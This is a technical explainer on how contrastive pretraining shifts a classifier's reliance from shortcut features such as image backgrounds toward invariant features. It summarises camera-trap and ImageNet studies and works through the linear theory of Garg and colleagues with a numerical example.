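# Why contrastive pretraining can amplify invariant features over shortcut features, and how the amplification is measured

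## What are invariant features, shortcut features and contrastive pretraining?

A shortcut is a property of the input that predicts the correct label in the training data but not where people later use the model. The background of a photograph is a well-documented example. Contrastive pretraining, which trains a neural network on unlabelled data, can make a classifier rely less on shortcuts than ordinary training on labels does, even though nothing in the procedure identifies them.

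### An animal and its background

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. The tagger labelled cows on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels described only the scene, with terms such as water, beach and seashore, and for another seaside photograph its closest label was "mammal". These three chosen photographs only illustrate the problem, so Beery and her co-authors measured it using images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from nine new locations. The classifier mislabelled 19.06% of animal images from the familiar locations and 41.04% from the new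 ones, though the mix of species was similar.

Background explains only part of that gap. When Beery and colleagues cropped each image to a box around the animal, the error rate fell to 8.14% at locations seen in training and 19.56% at new ones, which is still more than twice as high. Some background remains inside the box, but lighting and camera type also differ between locations.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and grouped them into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one test set the new background came from an image of the same class, and in another it came from an image of a random class. Both sets contain the same cut-and-paste artefacts, so any difference in accuracy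 between them reflects whether the background matches the object's class. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the random-class set. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, classified about 40–50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

How much a network relies on backgrounds depends on its training data. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with randomised backgrounds. It scored 15% on background-only images, barely above chance, and beat the ordinarily trained network by 17.3 points on objects with random backgrounds. It did worse than that network on unmodified photographs, where the background helps identify the object.

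Newer networks show the same sensitivity. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, inserted cut-out objects into 1,137 scenes and ranked each pairing by how closely the object's class was related to the class the scene originally showed. Across 35 models, accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 points from the most related pairings to the least related. It also fell for CLIP, a network that learns by matching images with captions. These declines are averages over scenes. For a minority of backgrounds, more often human-made than natural, accuracy rose as the pairings became less related.

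### Features and domains

The source is the domain that supplies labelled data, which in the camera-trap experiment is the ten training locations. The target is the domain where performance matters but a practitioner has no labels, here the nine new locations. Beery and her co-authors did have labels for the target, so they could count the errors. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share of target inputs that a model classifies correctly, here about 59%. In-distribution accuracy is the same share for source inputs not used in training, here about 81%.

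An invariant feature is a property of the input, such as the shape of a cow's body, that predicts the label in the same way in every domain considered. A shortcut feature, which much of the literature calls a spurious feature, predicts the label in the source domain but not in the target domain. Grass is a shortcut for "cow" when the source images show cows on pasture and the target images show them in any setting.

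Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, put the distinction formally. Suppose an input $x$ with label $y$ splits into two parts, $x^c$ and $x^s$, such that

$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

The part $x^c$ holds the invariant features and $x^s$ holds the shortcut features. In the example, cows have the same range of body shapes in both domains, but their range of backgrounds changes. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the pair of domains. If every cow in the target also stands on grass, grass is not a shortcut under this definition, and a classifier that relies on it will do well.

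*Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) uses a simplified model with a more extreme shortcut, which predicts the label perfectly in the source and is uncorrelated with it in the target. Real backgrounds usually lie somewhere in between.

A test on source data cannot expose a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A standard fully connected network classifies new images with the same layout correctly, but its accuracy falls to chance when the positions change, because it learned location and ignored shape. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the network cannot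 infer from the training data that shape was the intended rule, since both rules fit every example.

### Contrastive pretraining step by step

A neural network's encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which a classifier then uses as its input. Contrastive pretraining trains the encoder before any labels are used. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a simple version of this method.

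1. Draw a batch of inputs at random from the unlabelled data.
2. Alter each input twice, at random. Each alteration is an augmentation and its result is a view. SimCLR crops the image and resizes the crop, distorts its colours and blurs it. The two views of one image form a positive pair.
3. Pass every view through the encoder. SimCLR adds a small second network, the projection head, whose output enters the training loss; after training, the head goes and the encoder stays.
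4. Adjust the network so that the two views in each positive pair receive similar representations.
5. At the same time, keep the representations of different inputs varied.

Without the fifth step, an encoder could make all positive pairs agree perfectly by giving every input the same representation, which would retain no information about the data. Researchers call this outcome collapse, and methods differ mainly in how they prevent it.

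SimCLR treats all the other views in the batch as negatives and penalises the network when a view lies as close to them as to its own partner. For a batch of $N$ images, and so $2N$ views, the loss for a view $i$ with partner $j$ is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $z_i$ is the output for view $i$, sim is the cosine of the angle between two outputs, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The cost of collapse is easy to work out. If all outputs are identical, every similarity equals 1 and the fraction is $1/(2N-1)$. At a batch size of 4,096, which Chen and colleagues use by default, that is 1/8,191, for a loss of about 9.0. Any encoder that places each view nearer to its partner than to the rest of the batch achieves a lower loss.

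*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduces SwAV, which assigns each view to learned clusters and trains the network to predict one view's assignment from the other view. SwAV forces each batch to spread equally over the clusters, so the images cannot all share one assignment. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) correlates every output number for one view with every output number for the other, then pushes the correlation towards 1 for matching numbers and towards 0 for all other pairs. A constant output cannot meet these targets because it has no variation to correlate.

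Zbontar and colleagues tested whether both terms of their loss matter by training encoders on ImageNet and measuring how accurately a simple classifier could use the resulting representations. Accuracy was 71.4% with the full loss, 57.3% with only the term that makes the two views agree, and 0.1% with only the term that removes correlations, which is chance level for ImageNet's thousand classes. The correlation-removing term acts as a soft form of whitening, the rescaling of a representation so that every direction has unit variance and no two directions are correlated.

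Of the three methods, only SimCLR contrasts pairs of inputs directly, but Garg and colleagues also count SwAV and Barlow Twins as contrastive pretraining. They rely on the similarity between the methods, because their experiments use SwAV while their proofs use a version of Barlow Twins with an exact whitening constraint.

### How to judge a representation

A pretrained encoder does not yet classify anything, so researchers usually test it with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its representations, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in each one. Because the encoder is frozen, the probe can only use information that a weighted sum can extract from the existing representation.

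When source and target differ, the choice of labels used to train the probe matters a lot. A source probe is trained on source labels, the only labels a practitioner would have, while a target probe is trained on target labels, which a researcher can use for measurement. Garg and his co-authors evaluate both on target data. The target probe then estimates the best accuracy any linear classifier could reach with this representation, and the gap between the two probes' accuracies is the accuracy lost by choosing the weights on source data.

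Suppose a representation encodes both the cow's shape and the grass. A target probe can rely on shape and do well on beaches. A source probe may do poorly there with the same encoder, because grass also predicts the label in its training data, so training does little to favor shape over grass. If the representation holds no usable trace of shape, both probes fail. A low source-probe score alone therefore does not show whether the problem is in the encoder or the classifier.

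Contrastive pretraining is compared with a supervised baseline, a network trained from scratch to minimise its average error on labelled source data, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Garg and colleagues also train their baseline with strong augmentations, including random crops and flips, so augmentation alone cannot explain an advantage for contrastive pretraining. However, the baseline trains only on source images, while the contrastive encoder normally trains on unlabelled images from both the source and the target. A gap between their results can therefore reflect the objective, the additional images or both.

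### Two settings for unlabelled data

Researchers use unlabelled data for two problems. In semi-supervised learning, labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution, but labels are scarce. Garg and his co-authors imitated this by keeping 10% of the labels in their training sets. The difficulty is statistical, so more labels of the same kind would remove it. Shortcuts in the sense defined above do not arise, because a feature that truly predicts the label in the training distribution predicts it just as well at test time.

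In unsupervised domain adaptation, the source data is labelled, the target data is unlabelled, and the two follow different distributions. For example, a wildlife agency might have labelled images from ten old cameras and unlabelled images from nine new ones. More labels from the old cameras may not help much. In the simplified model of Garg and colleagues, even a supervised baseline with unlimited labelled source data falls short of the best achievable accuracy on the target, because the shortcut fits the source labels perfectly. They also assume that the classes occur in the same proportions in both domains and that the same classifier is optimal in both. Success on the target is therefore possible in principle, but the difficulty is finding that classifier without target labels.

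### Why should pretraining favour either feature?

Supervised training can learn a shortcut feature because the feature predicts the label. The contrastive objective uses no labels, but it rewards encoding whatever two views of one image share and other images lack. Both invariant and shortcut features fit that description. Two random crops of a photograph of a cow on a pasture will probably both contain grass, and both may contain part of the cow. Encoding either the grass or the cow helps match the two crops and distinguish them from a photograph of a street.

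If the shortcut is known, a well-chosen augmentation can suppress it. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of one image tend to share a distribution of colours, suspected that networks were matching crops by colour alone, and added random colour distortion. There is no equally simple way to scramble the background of an animal while leaving the animal intact, and in many problems the shortcut is unknown. Garg and colleagues therefore assume generic augmentations in their analysis. Each augmentation multiplies every coordinate of the input by its own random factor between 0 and 1, drawn in the same way for invariant and shortcut coordinates, so it carries no information about which is which. There is no obvious reason for such augmentations, combined with an objective that uses no labels, to change the balance between the two features.

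Garg and colleagues proved for their simplified linear model that contrastive pretraining strengthens the invariant feature relative to the shortcut when the shortcut varies enough in the target data. However, the shortcut remains in the representation, and a classifier trained on source labels still uses it.

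## Which features does a contrastive objective keep?

A linear encoder's outputs are weighted sums of the input's coordinates, and we can use matrix algebra to derive exactly which weighted sums contrastive pretraining produces. They depend on how much a feature varies between inputs and how much augmentation changes it.

### The constrained objective

Let $x$ be an input with $d$ coordinates, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be two views of it, drawn independently. The encoder is a matrix $\Phi$ that turns a view into $k$ numbers. Garg and colleagues study the problem

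$$\min_\Phi \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Phi a_1 - \Phi a_2 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[(\Phi a)(\Phi a)^\top\right] = I_k .$$

The expression on the left is the average squared distance between the two views' representations. The constraint on the right requires each output to have a mean square of 1 over all augmented views, and the product of any two different outputs to average zero. For data centred on zero, as in their model, the constraint makes the representation white. It also rules out collapse.

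Only two properties of the data enter the solution, and both are matrices:

$$\Sigma_A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad \widetilde{\Sigma} = \mathbb{E}_x[\tilde a(x)\, \tilde a(x)^\top], \qquad \tilde a(x) = \mathbb{E}[a \mid x].$$

$\Sigma_A$ measures how much augmented views vary in each direction. $\widetilde{\Sigma}$ measures how much inputs vary after all possible views of each input are averaged. The difference $\Sigma_A - \widetilde{\Sigma}$ is the variation that augmentation adds. Below, "signal" means the variation in $\widetilde{\Sigma}$ and "noise" means the variation that augmentation adds. Signal distinguishes one input from another, but it need not be related to the label.

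### Solving for the encoder

Take a single output first, $\varphi^\top a$ for some vector of weights $\varphi$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}(\varphi^\top a_1 - \varphi^\top a_2)^2 = 2\,\varphi^\top \Sigma_A \varphi - 2\,\varphi^\top \widetilde{\Sigma} \varphi .$$

The last term contains $\widetilde{\Sigma}$ because the two views are independent once the input is fixed, so the expected product of their outputs is the square of the average output. The constraint sets $\varphi^\top \Sigma_A \varphi$ to 1, so the loss is $2 - 2\,\varphi^\top \widetilde{\Sigma} \varphi$, and minimising it maximises $\varphi^\top \widetilde{\Sigma} \varphi$.

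Now substitute $u = \Sigma_A^{1/2}\varphi$. The constraint becomes the requirement that $u$ have length 1, and the quantity to maximise becomes $u^\top M u$, where

$$M = \Sigma_A^{-1/2}\, \widetilde{\Sigma}\, \Sigma_A^{-1/2}.$$

The maximum is at the top eigenvector of $M$. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. With $k$ outputs, the constraint also makes the vectors $u$ perpendicular to one another, and the best choice is the top $k$ eigenvectors. Collecting these as the columns of $U_k$ and undoing the substitution gives the solution that Garg and colleagues state as their Proposition 3:

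$$\Phi = U_k^\top \Sigma_A^{-1/2}.$$

Each eigenvalue $\mu$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of a direction's variance that remains after averaging over augmentations. Each direction the encoder keeps adds $2(1-\mu)$ to the loss.

In practice, Barlow Twins uses a finite penalty instead of enforcing whitening exactly, so Garg and colleagues also analyse that case. They prove that an encoder with a low total loss must be close to the exact solution, up to a linear transformation of its outputs. Their error bound is tight when augmentation heavily disturbs the directions the encoder discards, and it loosens as those directions become nearly as stable as the ones it keeps.

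### Selection and whitening

In the formula, $U_k$ selects directions by ranking them on the share of their variance that is signal, and $\Sigma_A^{-1/2}$ whitens them. These two operations are easiest to tell apart when the directions are independent. Each direction then has eigenvalue $\text{signal} / (\text{signal} + \text{noise})$ and encoder weight $1/\sqrt{\text{signal} + \text{noise}}$. The following example has one direction with a weak but stable signal and one with a strong signal that augmentation disturbs a lot.

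| | Stable direction | Strong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 4 |
| Noise from augmentation | 0.1 | 4 |
| Total variance | 1.1 | 8 |
| Eigenvalue (used for ranking) | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Weight after whitening | 0.95 | 0.35 |

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, would put the strong direction first for both the augmented views (8 against 1.1) and their averages (4 against 1). A contrastive encoder with one output instead keeps the stable direction and discards the strong one.

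With two outputs, the encoder keeps both directions. In general, when $k = d$, the solution is whitening followed by an arbitrary rotation. In this example, whitening still gives the stable direction 2.7 times the weight of the strong one.

This rescaling adds no information, and any linear classifier on the whitened features has an equivalent on the raw inputs, but it changes which classifier training selects. Suppose that in the labelled data both directions predict the label perfectly, with values of ±1 for the stable direction and ±2 for the shortcut. In their proofs, Garg and colleagues use a maximum-margin probe, the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the classes. On the raw inputs, this probe weights the stable direction and the shortcut 1 to 2. Whitening changes their values to about ±0.95 and ±0.71, and the probe's weights follow the same proportion. Converting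 that probe to a classifier on the raw inputs means multiplying by the whitening weights a second time, which gives about 3.6 to 1. The same labels therefore produce a classifier that relies mainly on the stable direction.

### When the ranking is arbitrary

Without augmentation, both views equal the input, so $\Sigma_A = \widetilde{\Sigma}$, $M$ is the identity matrix and every direction has an eigenvalue of 1. Garg and colleagues point out that $U_k$ can then be any set of $k$ perpendicular directions. An encoder with fewer outputs than inputs could discard the cow, the grass or anything else without worsening the objective.

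Some augmentations also leave all the eigenvalues tied. One example is multiplying the whole input by a single random factor, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The factor has a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3. If $\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the original inputs, then $\widetilde{\Sigma} = \Sigma/4$ and $\Sigma_A = \Sigma/3$, so every eigenvalue is 3/4.

The augmentation in Garg and colleagues' model multiplies each coordinate by its own random factor. A coordinate uncorrelated with all others has an eigenvalue of 3/4, however large its variance. But when $m$ coordinates carry the same value, the separate disturbances partly cancel in their sum, and the eigenvalue of that sum is $3m/(3m+1)$, which is 0.94 for five coordinates and 0.98 for twenty. A feature therefore ranks higher when many correlated coordinates share it, even though the augmentation treats all coordinates alike.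 A shortcut can be redundant in this way as easily as an invariant feature can.

### The constraint affects the ranking

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning*, describe contrastive learning as a generalisation of PCA. In their model, hidden variables generate each input, and augmentation leaves some of these variables unchanged and draws new values for the rest. They call the unchanged variables "invariant", but this report uses the word differently. Grass that appears in every crop would be invariant in their sense even if it is a shortcut, so "stable" is a safer word for what they mean.

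They begin with a simple loss that increases a view's similarity to its partner and decreases its similarity to a view of an unrelated input, where similarity is the inner product of the two representations. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the variance of the representation after averaging over augmentations. For a linear encoder this is ordinary PCA on the average views, and for a nonlinear encoder it is a nonlinear form of PCA. The solution of Garg and colleagues is also PCA on the average views, but after whitening with $\Sigma_A$.

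That extra step determines which direction ranks first in the table's example. Shi and colleagues limit the size of the encoder's weights but do not fix the variance of its outputs. Under their linear loss, the noise does not affect the scores, so the two directions score 1 and 4 and the strong direction ranks first. Therefore, not every objective that pulls positive pairs together favors the more stable direction.

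Shi and colleagues also analyze representations of fixed length under a broader class of losses, including the logistic loss common in practice. They prove that the best representation contains nothing that augmentation resamples. As the allowed length grows, the representation includes more of the stable features, and it tends to add a feature earlier if that feature often differs between two otherwise identical inputs.

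Shi and colleagues' main result concerns the mixture of data used for pretraining. They consider $T$ tasks that share some stable features and each have some of their own. An encoder pretrained on one task's data gives full weight to all of that task's features. An encoder pretrained on an even mixture covers every task but gives less weight to features specific to one task. If each task has as many features of its own as shared ones and both matter equally for the label, the task-specific features get a weight of $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the bound on a probe's error rises by a factor of about $\sqrt{T}$. With four tasks the bound doubles, so guaranteeing the same error takes about four times as many labels. They call this a trade-off between universality (usefulness for many tasks) and label efficiency (the ability to learn one task from few labels).

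Shi and colleagues tested it with MoCo v2, another contrastive method. They pretrained on a dataset similar to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then added house numbers, traffic signs and reduced ImageNet images. The average accuracy of linear probes across the four pretraining datasets rose from 18.3% to 20.1%, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.5% to 76.4%. The drop mostly affects frozen encoders. When they used all the CIFAR-10 training labels and trained the encoder as well, accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 92.9%.

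The explanation in terms of reduced weights depends on the weights being bounded. In the mixture, a feature that occurs in only one of $T$ tasks has $1/T$ of the variance of a shared one. If the encoder has enough outputs to keep the feature, exact whitening would multiply it by $\sqrt{T}$ to restore unit variance, so a linear encoder like the one Garg and colleagues study would emphasise rare features. The measured drop on CIFAR-10 fits the bounded-weight model better, but it could also have other causes, such as a network too small to represent four different datasets well. Under either constraint, the composition of the unlabelled data affects the balance between features even when the augmentations stay the same.

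### Optimal filters for natural images

In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) calculate what the preferred directions look like in photographs for simple networks, which the two analyses so far leave out. They simplify a SimCLR-type loss by assuming that the representation follows a Gaussian distribution. They fix the total variance of the outputs, whereas Garg and colleagues fix the variance of each output.

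If training adjusts only the last, linear layer, the best directions are those with the smallest average squared change under augmentation relative to their variance between images. For the two directions in the table, comparing an original with one augmented view gives ratios of 0.1 and 1, so the stable direction again comes first. A procedure called waterfilling then sets the scale. It divides the total variance into small portions and gives each one to whichever direction lowers the loss most. As a direction accumulates variance, each added portion lowers the loss less. At the temperature Torralba and Weiss use in their calculations, the stable direction gets about 86% of the variance and the strong one gets 14%. Directions that change too much under augmentation get none. If the remaining directions are about equally stable, their shares are nearly equal, an outcome Torralba and Weiss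 call partial whitening.

To apply this to images, they assume that image statistics are the same everywhere in the frame. The natural features are then spatial frequencies, whose strengths measure how much of an image consists of coarse or fine repeating patterns. In large images these strengths are almost uncorrelated, so the problem reduces to one ratio per frequency, as in the table.

Torralba and Weiss first consider crops that wrap around the edges of the image, changes of brightness and contrast, and a blur that removes only the finest detail. A network can measure the strength of the coarser frequencies in a way that none of these augmentations affects. All those frequencies are therefore equally good under the contrastive objective, and any selection of them is optimal. They conclude that there is no reason to expect such a representation to be useful for recognition. These augmentations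 visibly alter the image, but they leave the same problem as in the linear model without augmentation.

Adding random noise to the pixels breaks the tie. If $g$ is the expected power of a frequency and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, the ratio of change to variance is proportional to

$$\frac{2g + \sigma^2}{g^2},$$

which falls as the power rises. Coarse patterns have the most power in natural images, so selection favours them. Whitening works in the opposite direction, because it gives less weight to frequencies with more power. The combined result is an encoder that responds most strongly to frequencies in the middle of the range.

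Torralba and Weiss trained networks with one layer of filters on six synthetic and three real image datasets. For most augmentations, the filters converged to the wave patterns that the theory predicts. Torralba and Weiss then classified CIFAR-10 images by comparing each one with its nearest neighbours in the representation. Contrastive training improved accuracy considerably over random filters. But for most augmentations, a much simpler method that kept the top 32 principal components of the images and partially whitened them did about as well, reaching 47%, so most of the benefit in these small networks came from whitening.

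The exception was a stronger set of augmentations, common in practice, that includes flips, crops of random size and shape, and nonlinear colour changes. These produced filters that respond to small regions of the image and capture more than partial whitening does. Torralba and Weiss suggest, without proving it, that such filters change less between the two views. If so, selection contributes more when the augmentations are stronger.

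### What the linear analysis leaves out

A linear encoder is sensitive only to the second moments in $\Sigma_A$ and $\widetilde{\Sigma}$, and no weighted sum of pixels can detect a cow wherever it appears in the image. A deep network can, but its flexibility also weakens the theory's predictions. Shi and colleagues give an example with two stable binary features, the first of which is the label. An encoder can place the four combinations at the top, bottom, left and right of a circle, with one class at the top and bottom and the other at the left and right. They report that this arrangement is optimal for the contrastive loss. It preserves both features, but no straight line separates the classes, so a linear probe fails. An invertible linear encoder could not cause this failure, because the label would still be readable as a weighted sum of its outputs.

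The success of linear probes in practice must therefore depend partly on things the loss does not specify, such as the network's architecture and the course of training. Torralba and Weiss found that when several solutions have the same loss, the dynamics of gradient descent influence which one a network reaches. Lin and Mei's *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* gives a less restrictive theory, analysing SimCLR using summaries of the data that retain nearly all the relevant information.

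Simplifying the loss seems to do less harm than simplifying the encoder. When Torralba and Weiss trained a standard 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, their Gaussian loss gave nearly the same accuracy as the usual contrastive loss. Garg and colleagues report that the trends in their linear simulations persist with a deep encoder, provided it stays frozen after pretraining.

Even where the linear solution holds exactly, it does not distinguish between domains. The relative weights of cow and grass depend on $\Sigma_A$ and $\widetilde{\Sigma}$ for the pooled unlabelled images. Adding target images changes both matrices, because grass may appear with every cow in the source but vary independently of the animal in the target.

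## When does pretraining favour the invariant feature over the shortcut?

In the linear model of Garg and colleagues, whether pretraining favours the invariant feature depends mainly on how the shortcut behaves in the target data. If the shortcut follows the label in the source half of the pooled unlabelled data but varies independently of it in the target half, the encoder can represent the invariant and shortcut features separately, and random rescaling disturbs the larger feature more.

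### The two-domain data model

Each input has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and two blocks of coordinates. The invariant block $x_{in}$ has $d_{in}$ coordinates and the shortcut block $x_{sp}$ has $d_{sp}$. Garg and colleagues define the two domains as

$$\text{Source:}\quad x_{in} \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma y w^\star, \Sigma_{in}), \qquad x_{sp} = y\,\mathbf{1},$$

$$\text{Target:}\quad x_{in} \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma y w^\star, \Sigma_{in}), \qquad x_{sp} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{sp}^2 I).$$

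Here $w^\star$ is a unit vector that the learner is not given, and $\gamma$ is the margin along it. The covariance $\Sigma_{in} = \sigma_{in}^2(I - w^\star w^{\star\top})$ puts noise in every direction of the invariant block except $w^\star$. Projecting an input onto $w^\star$ therefore gives exactly $\gamma$ or $-\gamma$ in both domains, and a classifier that used only this projection would make no errors.

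The shortcut fits the source labels as well as the invariant feature does, because each shortcut coordinate equals the label. In the target, the shortcut is pure noise. Below, $w_{in}$ is the invariant direction $w^\star$ expressed in the full input space, and $w_{sp}$ is the direction that weights all shortcut coordinates equally.

Garg and colleagues use one set of parameters throughout, called Example 1, with $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma_{sp}^2 = 1$, $\sigma_{in}^2 = 0.05$, $d_{in} = 5$ and $d_{sp} = 20$. In the source, inputs lie at $\pm 0.5$ along the invariant direction and at $\pm\sqrt{20}$, or about $\pm 4.47$, along the shortcut direction. The shortcut coordinate is about nine times as large, so a supervised baseline relies on it heavily. In the target, the shortcut coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

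### A symmetric augmentation with unequal effects

The augmentation is symmetric because it rescales the coordinates in both blocks by random factors drawn from the same uniform distribution. Garg and colleagues give another reason for keeping it generic. If it removed only the shortcut, a supervised baseline trained with it on source data would already do well on the target.

The rescaling never removes the shortcut. It preserves the sign of each coordinate, so source views from the two classes never overlap in the shortcut block. Because 20 coordinates share the shortcut, their disturbances also largely cancel when summed. For a source input with label $+1$, the shortcut coordinates of a view add up to 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3.

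Applying the same augmentation rule to every coordinate can still add different amounts of noise to each. A uniform factor has a variance of 1/12, so rescaling a coordinate of value $v$ adds a variance of $v^2/12$, and larger coordinates receive more noise. In Example 1, if $w^\star$ weights the five invariant coordinates equally, each has a mean square of 0.09, compared with 1 for a shortcut coordinate, so augmentation adds about 11 times as much noise along the shortcut direction as along the invariant one.

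### What the theorem states

The main result is the paper's Theorem 5, stated formally as Theorem 14. It assumes that $w^\star = \mathbf{1}/\sqrt{d_{in}}$, so all invariant coordinates contribute equally. Augmentation then disturbs them all by the same amount, and the calculation separates into one part for $w_{in}$ and $w_{sp}$ and another for everything else.

Under this assumption, only two learned features contain either direction:

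$$\phi_1 = c_1 w_{in} + c_3 w_{sp}, \qquad \phi_2 = c_2 w_{in} + c_4 w_{sp}.$$

The quotients $c_1/c_3$ and $c_2/c_4$ are amplification ratios, the weight on the invariant direction divided by the weight on the shortcut direction. The theorem gives their values in a limit where the target noise $\sigma_{sp}$ grows while $\gamma\sqrt{d_{sp}}$ and $\sigma_{sp}^2/d_{sp}$ stay fixed. In the model's original parameters, the formulas are

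$$\frac{c_1}{c_3} \approx \frac{\gamma\,\sigma_{sp}^2}{2L\sqrt{d_{sp}}\;\sigma_{in}^2(1 - 1/d_{in})}, \qquad \left|\frac{c_2}{c_4}\right| \approx \frac{L\sqrt{d_{sp}}}{\gamma}, \qquad L = 1 + \frac{\sigma_{sp}^2}{d_{sp}}.$$

The first ratio approaches a constant, so $\phi_1$ never loses the shortcut. The second ratio grows without bound. The theorem's wording implies that the difference between this second ratio and its formula tends to 0, but the proof shows only that their quotient tends to 1.

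In this limit, the target becomes noisier, the invariant margin shrinks and the number of shortcut coordinates rises, all at the same time, so the limit does not describe what happens when only the noise increases. Its formulas are approximate for any particular dataset.

### Working through Example 1

The exact ratios for Example 1 follow from the definitions and the closed-form solution for the encoder. They require only the parts of $\widetilde{\Sigma}$ and $\Sigma_A$ that concern the two directions. Multiplying both matrices by 4 removes a common factor:

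$$4\widetilde{\Sigma} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1.118 \\ 1.118 & 10.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 4\Sigma_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & 1.118 \\ 1.118 & 10.833 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix contains the mean squares and products of the original inputs. The invariant entry is $\gamma^2 = 0.25$. The shortcut entry is 10.5, the average of 20 from the source and 1 from the target. The off-diagonal entry is 1.118, half of $\gamma\sqrt{d_{sp}} = 2.236$, because the two features vary together in the source but not in the target. Augmentation adds a third of a coordinate's mean square to each diagonal entry, which is 0.03 for the invariant direction and 0.333 for the shortcut. It does not change the off-diagonal entries, because the factors for different coordinates are independent.

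Equation 97 in the paper, which gives the general form of $\Sigma_A$, appears to contain two misprints. It has $1 + d_{in}/3$ where the definitions give $1 + 1/(3d_{in})$, and $\tfrac{4}{3}\sigma_{sp}^2$ where they give $\tfrac{2}{3}\sigma_{sp}^2$. A later lemma in the same appendix uses the correct forms, and rederiving the limits from the definitions gives the theorem's formulas.

A learned feature $\phi$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ satisfies $\widetilde{\Sigma}\phi = \mu\,\Sigma_A\phi$. For these matrices, that leads to the quadratic equation

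$$1.783\,\mu^2 - 3.148\,\mu + 1.375 = 0,$$

whose solutions are 0.973 and 0.792. Substituting each one back gives the weights.

| | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 0.973 | 0.792 |
| Size of the amplification ratio, exact | 1.35 | 8.25 |
| Size of the amplification ratio, limiting formula | 1.33 | 9.39 |

The limiting formulas are close even though 20 shortcut coordinates and a noise variance of 1 are not extreme values. The corresponding ratio in the source data is $0.5/4.47$, or about 0.11, so both features favour the invariant direction far more than the raw inputs do.

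The first feature, $\phi_1$, adds the two directions. In the target, its class means are only $1.35 \times 0.5$, or about 0.67, standard deviations of the shortcut noise from zero, so a classifier that used $\phi_1$ alone would often be wrong there. The second feature, $\phi_2$, is the shortcut minus 8.25 times the invariant feature. Its class means in the target are about 4.1 standard deviations from zero, enough to classify almost every input correctly if the classifier gives $\phi_2$ the right sign.

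The product of the two amplification ratios is 11.1, which equals the ratio of the augmentation noise along the two directions. This equality holds for any parameters in the model, because the learned features are perpendicular once each direction is measured in units of augmentation noise. Greater noise along the shortcut must therefore raise at least one of the two amplification ratios.

### What the target data contributes

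Garg and colleagues attribute the result to the noise that augmentation adds. In the target, rescaling amplifies the random variation along the shortcut direction, which makes the shortcut less useful for matching views. In the source, the same rescaling adds little noise compared with the shortcut's large, consistent signal, so keeping the shortcut still helps the encoder match views.

We can separate these effects by changing only the target noise in Example 1. The figures below follow from the same definitions, but Garg and colleagues do not report them.

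| Pretraining data | Ratio in $\phi_1$ | Size of ratio in $\phi_2$ | Eigenvalue of $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 1.24 | not determined | 0 |
| Both domains, $\sigma_{sp}^2 = 0$ | 0.66 | 8.37 | 0.80 |
| Both domains, $\sigma_{sp}^2 = 1$ | 1.35 | 8.25 | 0.79 |
| Both domains, $\sigma_{sp}^2 = 4$ | 3.47 | 8.00 | 0.79 |
| Both domains, $\sigma_{sp}^2 = 10$ | 7.94 | 7.69 | 0.78 |

In the source alone, the two features are perfectly correlated because each is the label multiplied by a constant. The encoder therefore has only one signal to encode, and $\phi_2$ captures only augmentation noise. Pooling source and target data lowers the correlation to 0.69, so the encoder can represent the two features separately. This holds even if the shortcut is absent from the target, as in the second row.

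More target noise mainly changes $\phi_1$, whose ratio rises from 0.66 to 7.94. With everything else fixed, the ratio would keep rising without limit as the noise increased. The theorem's conclusion that $\phi_1$ retains a fixed share of the shortcut therefore depends on the number of shortcut coordinates growing with the noise.

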